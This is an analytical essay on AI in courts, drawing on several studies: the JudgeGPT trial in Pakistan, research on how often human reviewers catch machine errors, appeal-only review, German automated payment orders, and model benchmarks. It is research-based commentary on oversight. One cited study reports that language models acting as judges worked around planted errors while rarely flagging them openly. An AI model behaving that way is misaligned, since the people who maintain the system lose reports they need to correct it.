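The main result, that courts resolved more cases, comes from comparing districts rather than the three groups of judges. Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge, and the latest counts stop at the end of 2024, before the generic-training and control groups started in February 2025. Mehmood and colleagues instead used the 487 judges who received access and targeted training in March 2024. They tested whether resolved cases increased more in districts where these 487 made up a larger share of the judges. In their fullest model,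 the number of extra cases a year is 9,239 multiplied by that share. The median district had a share of about 20%, which gives 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200.

That effect looks too large for how much the judges used the chatbot. An average district has about 20 judges, so 20% is four people. If those four account for all 1,848 extra cases, each resolved about 460 more in a year, or 38 a month, on top of the usual 120 or so. Yet the platform's records show only about 27 prompts a month per account between March and August 2024. A judge could reuse one good template in many cases, and the course may have improved work that never went through the chatbot. Even so, the extra cases outnumber the prompts, which suggests that something else contributed.

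One possible explanation is that districts with many keen volunteers might have been speeding up anyway. According to the trial's analysis plan, also titled *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in February 2024 and were randomly assigned to get access in March or September. But the number of volunteers in each district was not random, and districts with more of them would tend to have a higher share of trained judges. Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with high and low shares looked similar beforehand and had shown no clear difference in trend, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Nationally, closed cases rose from 3.3 million in 2023 to almost 5 million in 2024, so other factors had a much larger effect than a chatbot that year. The paper's summary statistics also seem to contain a mistake, since they give a maximum of 48 for the share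 of trained judges, which can't exceed 1.

An increase in resolved cases is plausible, but the 6.3% estimate is uncertain. So is the researchers' calculation that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved about $38.50, and that figure also leaves out the labour needed to build and support the tool. Judges with access did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

### Did the rulings get worse?

Appeals fell slightly, by an estimated 0.2 or less per 1,000 resolved cases at median exposure, compared with an average of about 19 per 1,000 across districts. The evidence for any drop is weak, and it is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes at once. The result is evidence against a surge of rushed rulings that losers immediately challenged. It is weaker evidence about errors, because appeals are a poor measure of errors in any court and because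 they follow rulings with a delay. A court that speeds up late in the year adds resolved cases to the 2024 figures before all the resulting appeals arrive.

These were also appeals within the district courts, where another judge hears the challenge. Higher courts in Pakistan often take years, so Mehmood and colleagues could not yet count reversals. The court data cover only one year after the first judges gained access, which is too short to tell whether the extra rulings will stand.

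The researchers also asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the intervention, and to pick the better one in clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. It picked the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with access and targeted training, against 42% in the control group. This estimate is based on opinions from only 259 judges across all the groups, and by one of the paper's own tests, the difference could be due to chance.

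To check the model's grading, two Pakistani attorneys independently rated 90 of the pairs without knowing which opinion came first. Leaving out ties, the model agreed with the attorneys 70.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%). Chance agreement would be 50%. The grades could still be biased, because judges with access wrote opinions containing more AI-generated text, and a language model may favour prose that resembles its own. The judges submitted the opinions as part of their course, so the sample may not represent their daily work. Most importantly, the graders compared finished opinions and did not decide the cases from the evidence, so they could have preferred a well-written opinion that ordered the wrong person to pay.

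The researchers found no clear change in readability, length or biased language about gender or religion. They warn in their ethics appendix that access without targeted training may reduce the quality of opinions, but their main results don't show this. The estimate for the group given access without targeted training is positive and very imprecise.

### What the judges asked JudgeGPT to do

JudgeGPT was a general assistant, and judges used it for more than drafting. The chat logs show how they used it, so they are more informative about sign-off than the court totals. Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to classify each judge's requests by purpose. More than half were for information, such as an explanation of a procedure. In about 17%, the judge had already made the decision and wanted the software to carry out a defined task, such as drafting an order for an acquittal or correcting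 grammar. In another 18%, the judge handed over a substantial part of the judging by asking the software to choose the outcome, produce the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts.

Judges in this trial therefore asked for help about as often before deciding as after. In a separate classification by task, requests for help in choosing the ruling made up about 8%, so not all of the 18% handed over the result. In one of these requests, a judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

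The targeted course taught judges to check outputs against sources and warned them about open-ended legal questions, where invented answers are more likely. Judges who took it used JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarising documents, and less for open-ended questions, than judges who had access but only generic training. The course also seems to have encouraged judges to decide first and then give the software a defined task. The paper does not quantify how training changed the share of requests that left the judging to JudgeGPT.

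A smaller share could still mean more delegation in total, because trained judges used the tool so much more. If about 18% of a trained judge's 212 prompts delegated part of the judging, that is 38 prompts, more than the roughly 25 that a judge with generic training sent in total. Even if all 25 were delegations, trained judges would have delegated more unless their share was below 12%. A share that low is unlikely, since trained judges made up most of the users behind the 18% average. Training probably led judges to use the tool more sensibly and also to hand it more decisions.

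The logs can't show what a judge was thinking. A judge who had privately decided to refuse bail, then typed in the facts and asked for an order, would count as having delegated the decision. If another judge took the outcome from a public chatbot and asked JudgeGPT only to tidy the wording, that request would count as a task the judge had specified. Courts could get better evidence by having judges record a provisional outcome before they open a draft. Comparing that record with the draft and the signed ruling would show how often the draft changed the judge's mind, and in whose favour.

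## How often do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

The catch rate is the share of a machine's wrong decisions that a human reviewer corrects. How well sign-off works depends on this rate, but nobody appears to have measured it for judges who review drafts written by language models. The available evidence comes from people doing similar work, such as bail judges who use risk scores and law students who check debt claims.

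A reviewer can also do harm by changing decisions that were right. If a machine gets a share *m* of cases wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *k* of those but wrongly changes a share *s* of the correct ones, the final error rate is *m* × (1 − *k*) + (1 − *m*) × *s*. If a machine errs in 10% of deposit cases, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but wrongly changes 5% of its correct decisions, the final error rate is 4% + 4.5%, or 8.5%, which is only slightly better than the machine alone. If a better machine errs in only 2% of cases, the same reviewer raises the error rate to 0.8% + 4.9%, or 5.7%, and the parties would have been better off without the review. Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence* that researchers have studied for decades how often people in cockpits, control rooms and clinics accept correct output and catch incorrect output, but that legal AI has no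 such body of evidence.

### Why confirming a draft differs from deciding a case

Automation bias leads reviewers to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for other information. In one study of drug prescribing, errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly advised against a drug. Anchoring leads people to start from the first figure or opinion they see and adjust too little. If a machine's draft awards £150 for the scorched worktop, a judge with automation bias signs it. An anchored judge who would have awarded £100 without seeing the draft cuts the award only to £135 and believes the decision was independent. Anchoring is harder to spot because the judge did change the draft.

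A judge who is confirming a machine's draft looks for faults in what it says. This works for what Williams calls errors of commission, such as an invented case, which the judge can look up. But the judge can find errors of omission, such as leaving out a tenant's photograph of the kitchen, only by redoing the work.

A draft also contains decisions that nobody thinks of as rulings. Dominguez Braswell (2026), a US judge, describes the "micro-judgments" about framing and assumptions inside every ruling, and warns that badly designed AI can hide them. Fluent prose makes the problem worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish adjudicators assessed language models' answers to the qualifying exam for the country's National Appeal Chamber. They found serious errors of legal logic and warned that such text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models probably make fewer of these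 errors, but reviewers who rarely find one may stop looking for them.

### Wrong advice before and after a verdict

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge a case better if they decide before seeing the machine's answer. In the first experiment, 150 Spanish adults read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. About half the participants saw the rating first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own verdict. The others gave their own verdict first. Everyone could answer high, medium or low.

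| Case with the wrong rating | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the rating first (76 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own verdict was right | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right answer when confirming or modifying the rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Accepted the wrong rating | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The difference between the two groups' own verdicts was medium-sized (Cramér's V = 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1). But when the people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating, the share with the right answer fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, and the two groups no longer differed reliably.

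Few people accepted the wrong rating outright. By subtraction, 67 of the 150 ended on "medium", which neither accepts nor corrects the machine's error. Some were probably being cautious, since participants often missed the right answer even without bad advice. In the two cases with a correct rating, only 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it got both verdicts right, against 63.2% of those who saw it first, so early advice helped when it was right.

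That benefit disappeared in the second experiment, but the harm from wrong advice remained. In this experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine easier cases, three of which had a wrong machine rating, and estimated the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the rating to guilt, people who judged before seeing the rating gave an average of 18.1, and people who judged after seeing it gave 28.2 (d = 0.53, a medium effect). When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the rating to innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8 (d = 0.48). Wrong advice moved verdicts by about ten points, though the average stayed on the correct side of the midpoint.

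Once both groups had seen the ratings, about 30% of each got all three misleading cases right. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the wrong advice had again made the people who judged first less accurate. The second experiment can't show that drop directly, because participants gave their first verdict on the 100-point scale and their later one as high, medium or low. Getting all three right is also a strict test, since someone who is right two times in three would pass it only about 30% of the time.

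### Officials who rarely disagree and judges who often do

Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. According to figures they cite from Saura and Aragó, officials there depart from the algorithm only 3.2% of the time. Yet only about 18% of the prisoners RisCanvi rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The two figures suggest that many mistakes get through, but they don't give a catch rate. The 18% covers only high-risk ratings, and officials may have good reason to agree with many of the lower ones. Officials also have a reason to accept a rating whether or not it is accurate, because a second person must validate any change to it.

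Bail judges in the United States depart from their tools' recommendations far more often. Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, across 1,891 cases, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time when the score was available, and that the score made no significant difference to the rate of mistaken releases or detentions.

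The trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part, and that the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore a score that is missing half the time, and might rely on it more if it were in every file. The 70% also includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision without the score.

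*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released.

To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use results from judges who released nearly everyone below a given score to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

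About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A court couldn't reserve overrides for its best judges, because the estimates are too imprecise to identify them individually.

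Reviewers can therefore override a machine often and still be poor at correcting its mistakes. The benchmark is fairer here than in most courts because, by law, these judges were to consider only the risk of misconduct.

### Why the findings differ

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that research on risk scores in court shows no sign of over-reliance. They attribute the gap between courts and laboratories partly to the information available. Experiments usually give people a short, tidy file, whereas a judge also sees police reports and the defendant's demeanour, some useful and some noise. Judges may also have aims other than accurate prediction. Workload and individual thinking style also affect how people respond to automated advice.

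But deference to the machine varies both among laboratory studies and among working systems. Officials who use RisCanvi, a working system in Catalonia, almost always agree with it. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who had already made a prediction changed it in only 7% of cases after seeing the machine's. How an institution sets up the task probably matters more than whether the setting is a laboratory or a court. A bail judge makes a decision with a score in the file, while a RisCanvi official starts from the machine's answer and needs a colleague's approval to change it. A judge who starts from a machine's draft ruling is closer to the RisCanvi official.

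Experience can also make judges rely on a machine more or less. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that risk scores influenced criminal sentences but that judges appeared to use them less over time. Albright, an economist, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation gets less of the blame if the defendant reoffends. That incentive would also apply to a draft ruling, largely regardless of whether the judge trusts the machine.

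### Reviewing language models

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document drafting out of their review, so their reassuring conclusion does not cover it. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often sitting judges catch errors in a language model's draft. In the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues studied how many cases courts resolved and the quality of opinions, but not how many of the chatbot's mistakes judges noticed.

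The closest evidence comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to the claim, so no opponent is there to point out errors. Staff attorneys at the Los Angeles County Superior Court review as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, spending about four minutes on each to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, but the researchers found that six had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late.

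The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links to the passage it relied on. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 real cases each. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than students without it, and 25.9% faster. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

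These results are good, but the task suited human review. The assistant might report that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 and highlight the sentence with the date, which a reviewer can check in seconds. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which verifiable evidence reduced over-reliance, while free-form explanations increased it. A draft ruling contains both kinds of material. A judge can check when the landlord last decorated, but no highlighted sentence can prove that a scorched worktop is worth £150. Checking citations also won't reveal a relevant page that the software missed.

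### When review becomes a formality

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) argues that people generally can't perform the oversight that policies ask of them. Requiring it anyway can legitimise bad systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

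This is a serious objection to a court whose only safeguard is a reviewer's signature. It has less force where a court has tested its reviewers and published what they missed. Review without AI may also be poor, since the court missed all six serious defects in the default judgments without any AI. A machine with mediocre supervision could improve on that, although Green could fairly reply that the court should prove it first.

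Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, predicts that even if review starts well, judges will spend less time checking the software as their confidence in it grows. Vos also predicts that a judge presented with 1,000 machine decisions will inevitably come to approve them under economic and time pressure. Checking 1,000 deposit drafts properly, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours. Spending four minutes on each, as staff in Los Angeles do on a default judgment, would take about 67 hours.

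"Inevitably" is too strong as a general rule. Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges who overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, even though their hearings usually lasted under five minutes. But a bail judge can disagree by choosing a different outcome, while a judge who rejects a draft ruling has to write another. Judges short of time tend to choose whichever answer takes the least work, so Vos's prediction is more convincing for drafts than for risk scores.

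### Can courts make review stronger?

Having the judge decide before seeing the draft may reduce anchoring, but the evidence is mixed. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In Agudo and colleagues' own first experiment, however, wrong advice undid most of the benefit. They suggest that a third person should resolve disagreements. If the judge's award differed widely from the draft's, a colleague could choose between them without knowing which figure came from the machine. This should work better than asking the first judge to reconsider. Having the judge decide first also takes more work, because the judge has to decide every case in full and the software saves only the writing.

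Courts could measure the catch rate by slipping drafts with known mistakes into a judge's queue, counting how many the judge corrects, and withdrawing the rest before they reach the parties. The mistakes should include omissions as well as false citations, since a judge who catches every invented case may still not notice that a draft omits a photograph. The court should also include sound drafts to find out how often judges make them worse. The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If a judge catches 14 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so the test is better suited to assessing a whole court than to ranking individual judges.

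The court would also have to decide whether a judge who avoids a mistake without pointing it out has caught it. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) planted errors in lawyers' arguments and had language models play the judge. The models adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but under ordinary instructions they openly corrected it in only 9%. Telling them they had a duty to correct errors raised this to 25%. Human judges may respond differently, but if they work around a mistake without reporting it, they protect the parties in that case while the people who maintain the software don't learn about it.

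Publishing how often judges change drafts is cheaper but much less informative. Suppose two courts each review 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and each changes 50. In the first court, 40 changes correct errors and ten make correct drafts wrong, which leaves 20 wrong rulings. In the second, five changes correct errors and 45 make correct drafts wrong, which leaves 90. Both courts would publish a change rate of 5%. Setting a target for that rate would be even worse, because judges could meet it by rewording sentences. The change rate becomes useful if a second judge decides a random sample of the same files without seeing the drafts, and the court reports whether changes brought rulings closer to that judge's result and which party they favored.

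Caps on caseload would address the pressure that worries Vos, but the evidence for them is indirect. Law students working without AI, with up to ten minutes per case, rejected eight of 11 requests that had disqualifying defects. The court spent about four minutes per case and rejected none of six. But the students also had a checklist, which may have helped as much as the extra minutes and would cost a court almost nothing. A cap also reduces the time savings that justified the software. If judges spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 deposit drafts, they need 333 hours, compared with 500 to decide the cases themselves. The extra time will help a judge who uses it to open the file and look for the photograph, but it will do less for the weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, who gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address.

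## Can a machine give the first ruling if a person can hear the appeal?

If a court's judges can't properly check a thousand draft rulings, the court could issue the machine's rulings, such as the £750 order in the deposit dispute, and have judges hear only the cases in which a party objects.

### The case for people only on appeal

*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument for this arrangement, though mainly with medicine in mind. It proposes that organisations let an algorithm decide and bring in a human expert only when somebody affected asks for one. The idea comes from the courts, but the paper applies it to decisions such as who receives a donated kidney, and acknowledges that little direct evidence compares this approach with other ways of involving people. The human reviewers would work inside the hospital or company, so a patient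 who loses there may still be able to sue, whereas a litigant whose appeal fails usually has nowhere else to go.

The first reason Cohen and colleagues give for this arrangement is that experts would spend time only on contested decisions. Judges working alone would need 500 hours for the 1,000 deposit cases. If parties appeal 200 of the machine's rulings and each appeal takes an hour, judges spend 200 hours. If they appeal 500, the judges save no time. A court has more reason than a hospital to expect many appeals, because a civil ruling nearly always disappoints somebody, and one that splits the money may disappoint both sides. To limit appeals, Cohen and colleagues suggest fees, penalties for frivolous appeals, or letting reviewers choose which cases to take. They would also provide free "appeal assistants" for people who need help. But if judges could refuse appeals, some litigants would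 never get a human decision.

Appeals can also bring in information that the algorithm lacked. A kidney-allocation system may sensibly count the distance between donor and recipient but handle a patient in Hawaii badly because Hawaii is so remote. Court appeals are less likely to add information, since both parties have already submitted their evidence. But a tenant who reads that the machine relied on the landlord's inventory may remember that she was in hospital on the day she supposedly signed it. Many appeal courts restrict evidence that a party could have produced earlier, and a machine-first court that kept this restriction would lose much of the benefit.

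Cohen and colleagues also argue that appeals give people a voice, and cite research suggesting that a chance to appeal makes a procedure seem fairer. In court, a party has a right to be heard before the decision as well as after it. Submissions to a machine satisfy that right only if the machine responds sensibly to arguments.

The reason that applies best to machine rulings is that judges who hear only appeals review fewer correct rulings, and so wrongly change fewer. Suppose the machine gets 950 of the 1,000 deposit cases right and judges wrongly change 5% of the correct rulings they review. They would wrongly change about 48 if they reviewed every case, but only about five if the parties appealed 95 of the correct rulings. This risk is real, since most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm they overrode. However, a mistake nobody appeals will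 stand, and the argument fails if judges working alone would have made fewer mistakes than the machine.

Cohen and colleagues would leave moral questions to the appeal stage too, and they suggest hearing similar appeals together. They describe a hospital algorithm that used past health costs to measure need, and so recommended fewer resources for Black patients than for equally sick white patients. That problem would show up in a large group of files but might not in a single patient's. Similarly, a judge who hears forty appeals about one inventory company could spot invented entries that forty judges hearing one appeal each would miss.

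### Payment orders in Germany

German courts have used software in this way since 1982, without modern AI. A creditor who wants to collect an unpaid bill can apply for a payment order. *Judicial dunning process (payment order)*, official guidance on the FIM Portal, tells creditors to check before applying that they don't expect the debtor to object. The software checks the form, queries any errors and issues the order, which the court posts to the debtor. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, the order must state that the court has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money.

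The debtor then has two weeks to object and doesn't have to give reasons. After an objection, either side can have the case moved to an ordinary court, where a judge considers the claim for the first time. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, which has the effect of a default judgment. The debtor has another two weeks to challenge the order before it becomes final.

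In an older account of the procedure, Šijanski and Barber describe a computer that handles the claim and all further dealings with the parties, except in unusual cases. Every German state now uses automation for payment orders, according to the European e-Justice Portal. Courts in North Rhine-Westphalia received 1,802,138 payment-order cases in 2025, 42% more than in 2021, according to the state justice ministry's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026). The local court in Stuttgart has handled about 30 million such cases since 1982 and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, according to a project report by the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg, the state premier's office.

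The same report gives an average of 42 days from the application to the enforcement order. Very little of that is computing time, since the FIM Portal's *Applying for an order for payment* says that courts usually process applications on the day they arrive. The rest is mostly post, the debtor's time to object and the wait for the creditor's next application. A faster machine could hardly shorten the process without giving debtors less time to respond.

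### Automatic online conviction in England and Wales

The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 created a similar criminal procedure. It covers minor offences that can't lead to prison, and the government said it would start with fishing without a licence and travelling on a train or tram without a ticket. An adult defendant could plead guilty online and choose automatic conviction. The system would then convict the defendant and impose a standard penalty, with no magistrate involved. Anyone who wanted to deny the offence or explain the circumstances would use the ordinary procedure.

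A magistrates' court could later set aside a conviction or replace a penalty that it considered unjust. Ministers had not brought the procedure into force by 2025, and it still appears to be unused. Commentators sometimes confuse it with the single justice procedure, which courts use heavily but in which a magistrate decides each case on paper.

In both the German and the English procedure, the software only has to establish that a form is complete, a deadline has passed or a defendant has ticked a box. It doesn't have to weigh contested evidence, because the German order rests on the debtor's silence and the English conviction would rest on the defendant's plea. Germany's long experience is good evidence that a legal system can run automatic first orders on a very large scale when people can easily opt out of them, but it is no evidence that a machine can decide a disputed fact, such as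 who scorched a worktop. If a landlord and tenant disagreed about that, a German payment order wouldn't settle it, because one of them would object and a judge would have to start from the beginning.

### The Estonian robot judge

Estonia has never let a machine decide contested court cases, though many articles about AI in court claim that it does. The claim goes back to March 2019, when *Wired* reported that the Estonian justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" for disputes over less than €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. In 2022 the ministry published a correction, saying that it was not developing an AI judge to replace human judges, for small claims or for court cases in general. It said it was looking for ways to automate procedural steps and reduce the courts' workload.

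Private dispute resolution has gone further, though Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, said only that he doubted humans decide eBay's disputes. Private rulings still depend on public courts when the loser won't pay. In 2018, for example, the Dutch company e-Court got into a dispute with the judiciary over whether courts should enforce its largely automated awards against debtors.

### Should courts allow it?

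Vos thinks AI will inevitably decide cases in some fields, because it will be reliable, cheaper and faster than a judge. He has suggested personal injury compensation as an early candidate. In his April speech, he cited a French report by Le Club des Juristes that recommends considering algorithms for such claims, and said calculating damages is largely mechanical once a machine has access to every relevant recent ruling. That is plausible for a broken wrist with a full medical record, but less so when the two sides disagree about whether the claimant is exaggerating the pain.

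He would not let courts impose such rulings yet. He says that the models needed for particular kinds of dispute still have to be built and tested for reliability and bias, and that Parliament would have to change the law after a careful debate. Parliament may take a long time. In 2016, Lord Briggs, a UK Supreme Court judge, recommended a committee to write rules for online courts. Parliament legislated for the committee in 2022, but by May 2026 the committee had not issued any final rules (Briggs, 2026, *AI and Civil Justice*).

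Vos also wants the parties to give fully informed consent, a condition he repeated in Sydney in August, according to Sinha (2026), in *UK judge says AI will decide cases but warns Australia*. Vos is more relaxed about arbitration, because the parties already choose their own procedure. Consent is hard to obtain once a dispute has begun, because a landlord who is holding the deposit gains from delay and has little reason to agree to a ruling in minutes. If the landlord puts a consent clause in the tenancy agreement, the tenant signs it years before she knows what the dispute will be about. Vos predicts that acceptance will "rapidly become automatic", and consent that everyone gives without thinking offers little protection.

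Briggs worries most about the volume of claims. AI can already turn an angry account of a grievance into a passable legal claim for almost nothing, and he expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized civil claims as a result. The civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year until the pandemic, and he doubts that taxpayers will fund enough extra judges or that using AI only for summaries and research would save enough time. This is a serious argument for letting machines rule first, but the same tools can write appeals. If they make challenging a ruling as easy as filing a claim, many of these cases will reach human judges anyway.

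Briggs thinks the public should decide whether machines replace judges. He guesses that people would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if they could lose their liberty, their home, access to their children or all their money. He bases this on conversations he had during his review ten years ago, not on a survey. It would also be hard to draw this line by claim size, because losing a £1,200 deposit is a nuisance to one tenant but prevents another from renting anywhere else.

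Some critics would keep machines away from even small tasks. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers. They are responding to proposals that range from interpreting one contract term to deciding whole cases. Better models could overcome their objection, but might not overcome one from Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A right of appeal would put a human in that role only in cases where someone appealed.

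Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. This matters a great deal for a system that relies on appeals. If the decisive reason stated in a ruling is the landlord's inventory, the tenant will spend her appeal attacking the inventory. But the decision may have depended on something else, such as the order in which the model read the documents.

### Strict judges

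A language model would probably make different mistakes from a human judge. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Sympathy influenced the human judges. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment, and no prompt that Posner and Saran tried made it behave more like the judges.

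They see the judges' flexibility as a strength, because it lets them depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Because GPT-4o decided much as students do, they infer, in a passage quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Norton, that it judged worse than the professionals. That inference is weak, since the students may have been right about the law and the judges may have been swayed by something that should not have counted. The human sample is also small, at about eight judges per version of the case.

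In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) treats strictness as an advantage. He imagines a country in 2030 where a state-run model decides cases and also tells people in advance how it would rule. A landlord could then ask whether the repainting was recoverable before spending £600 on it. But strictness has drawbacks even in small cases. If the tenant files her claim a day late because of a funeral, and the rules give the court discretion to accept it, a good judge would probably do so. A model that keeps to the usual deadline would reject the claim, and the tenant would have to appeal to have it accepted.

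The machines look better in Posner's later work. In a complicated exercise about which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes. The task suited the models because the rules were clear and the facts were given.

Newer models still lean towards strictness, though they now match courts' decisions most of the time. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 128 real criminal cases from a collection that spans 18 countries. The models received the evidence, the possible statutes and comparable precedents, and had to choose the charge, the outcome and the sentence. For each case, lawyers had written up the court's real judgment and two bad ones, one that applied the statute without regard to the circumstances and one that relied on legal grounds the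 record didn't support. The researchers checked which of the three judgments each model's outcome was closest to.

| Model | Closest to the court's judgment | Closest to the over-strict one | Closest to the unsupported one | Exact sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 74.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% | 75.8% |
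| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |

Across the four commercial models, 39 of the 53 errors were over-strict, though Gemini's were almost evenly split. The three open-weight models, which a court could run on its own computers to keep its files confidential, erred more often and tended to be too lenient.

The commercial models' scores may overstate their ability. Two human judges would often give different sentences for the same crime, so it is surprising that GPT-5.6 reproduced the exact sentence in 85% of cases. The cases came from publicly released recordings, and although the researchers disguised the participants and withheld the outcomes, the models' training data may have included accounts of some of them. The benchmark also treats the court's decision as correct, so it can't show whether a model did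 better than the court.

Tu and colleagues also built a system of several AI agents around a small open-weight model, which brought its performance close to that of the commercial models. When they replaced the audio recordings with written descriptions, the system's average accuracy fell by 24 percentage points, which is a warning for courts that work only on paper.

### Judges that follow the better advocate

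A first-instance judge has to choose between two sides that are both trying to be convincing. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the quality of the advocates affects a model's ruling. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. The researchers then randomly paired arguments by different advocates, one for each side, and showed them with the facts to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different settings.

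Each advocate argued for both sides of every case, so the merits of the cases should cancel out over many trials. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, every advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25, which is how far the winner's success rate is above one half.

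Every AI judge favoured the stronger advocates. On average, the stronger advocate won 58% to about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The best advocate beat the worst between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large commercial models were steadier than most, but even with them the best advocate won roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of trials against the worst.

Judges should be open to good arguments, as Suttle told The Irish Times (*Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI*, 2026), but not so open that the more skilful advocate wins regardless of the law and the facts. The experiment can't show where the AI judges were too easily persuaded, because these were hard cases with no agreed answer and no human judges heard the same arguments. Nobody knows whether human judges would have been steadier. Advocates became slightly more successful when the researchers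 gave them a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that legal substance accounted for part of the effect. Routine deposit cases probably leave less room for advocacy.

The order of the arguments should not affect the result, but when Suttle and Lillis swapped it, between 11% and 58% of results changed, depending on the judge. Some of this is ordinary randomness. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual answer in 8–11% of runs, so randomness alone may explain the 11% of its results that changed after the swap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual answer in only 3–5% of runs but changed its result in 16–18% of cases after the swap. A court could run every case twice, with the arguments in both orders, and send the case to a human judge if the results differ. This would cost little, but it would not catch a model that followed the better advocate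 both times.

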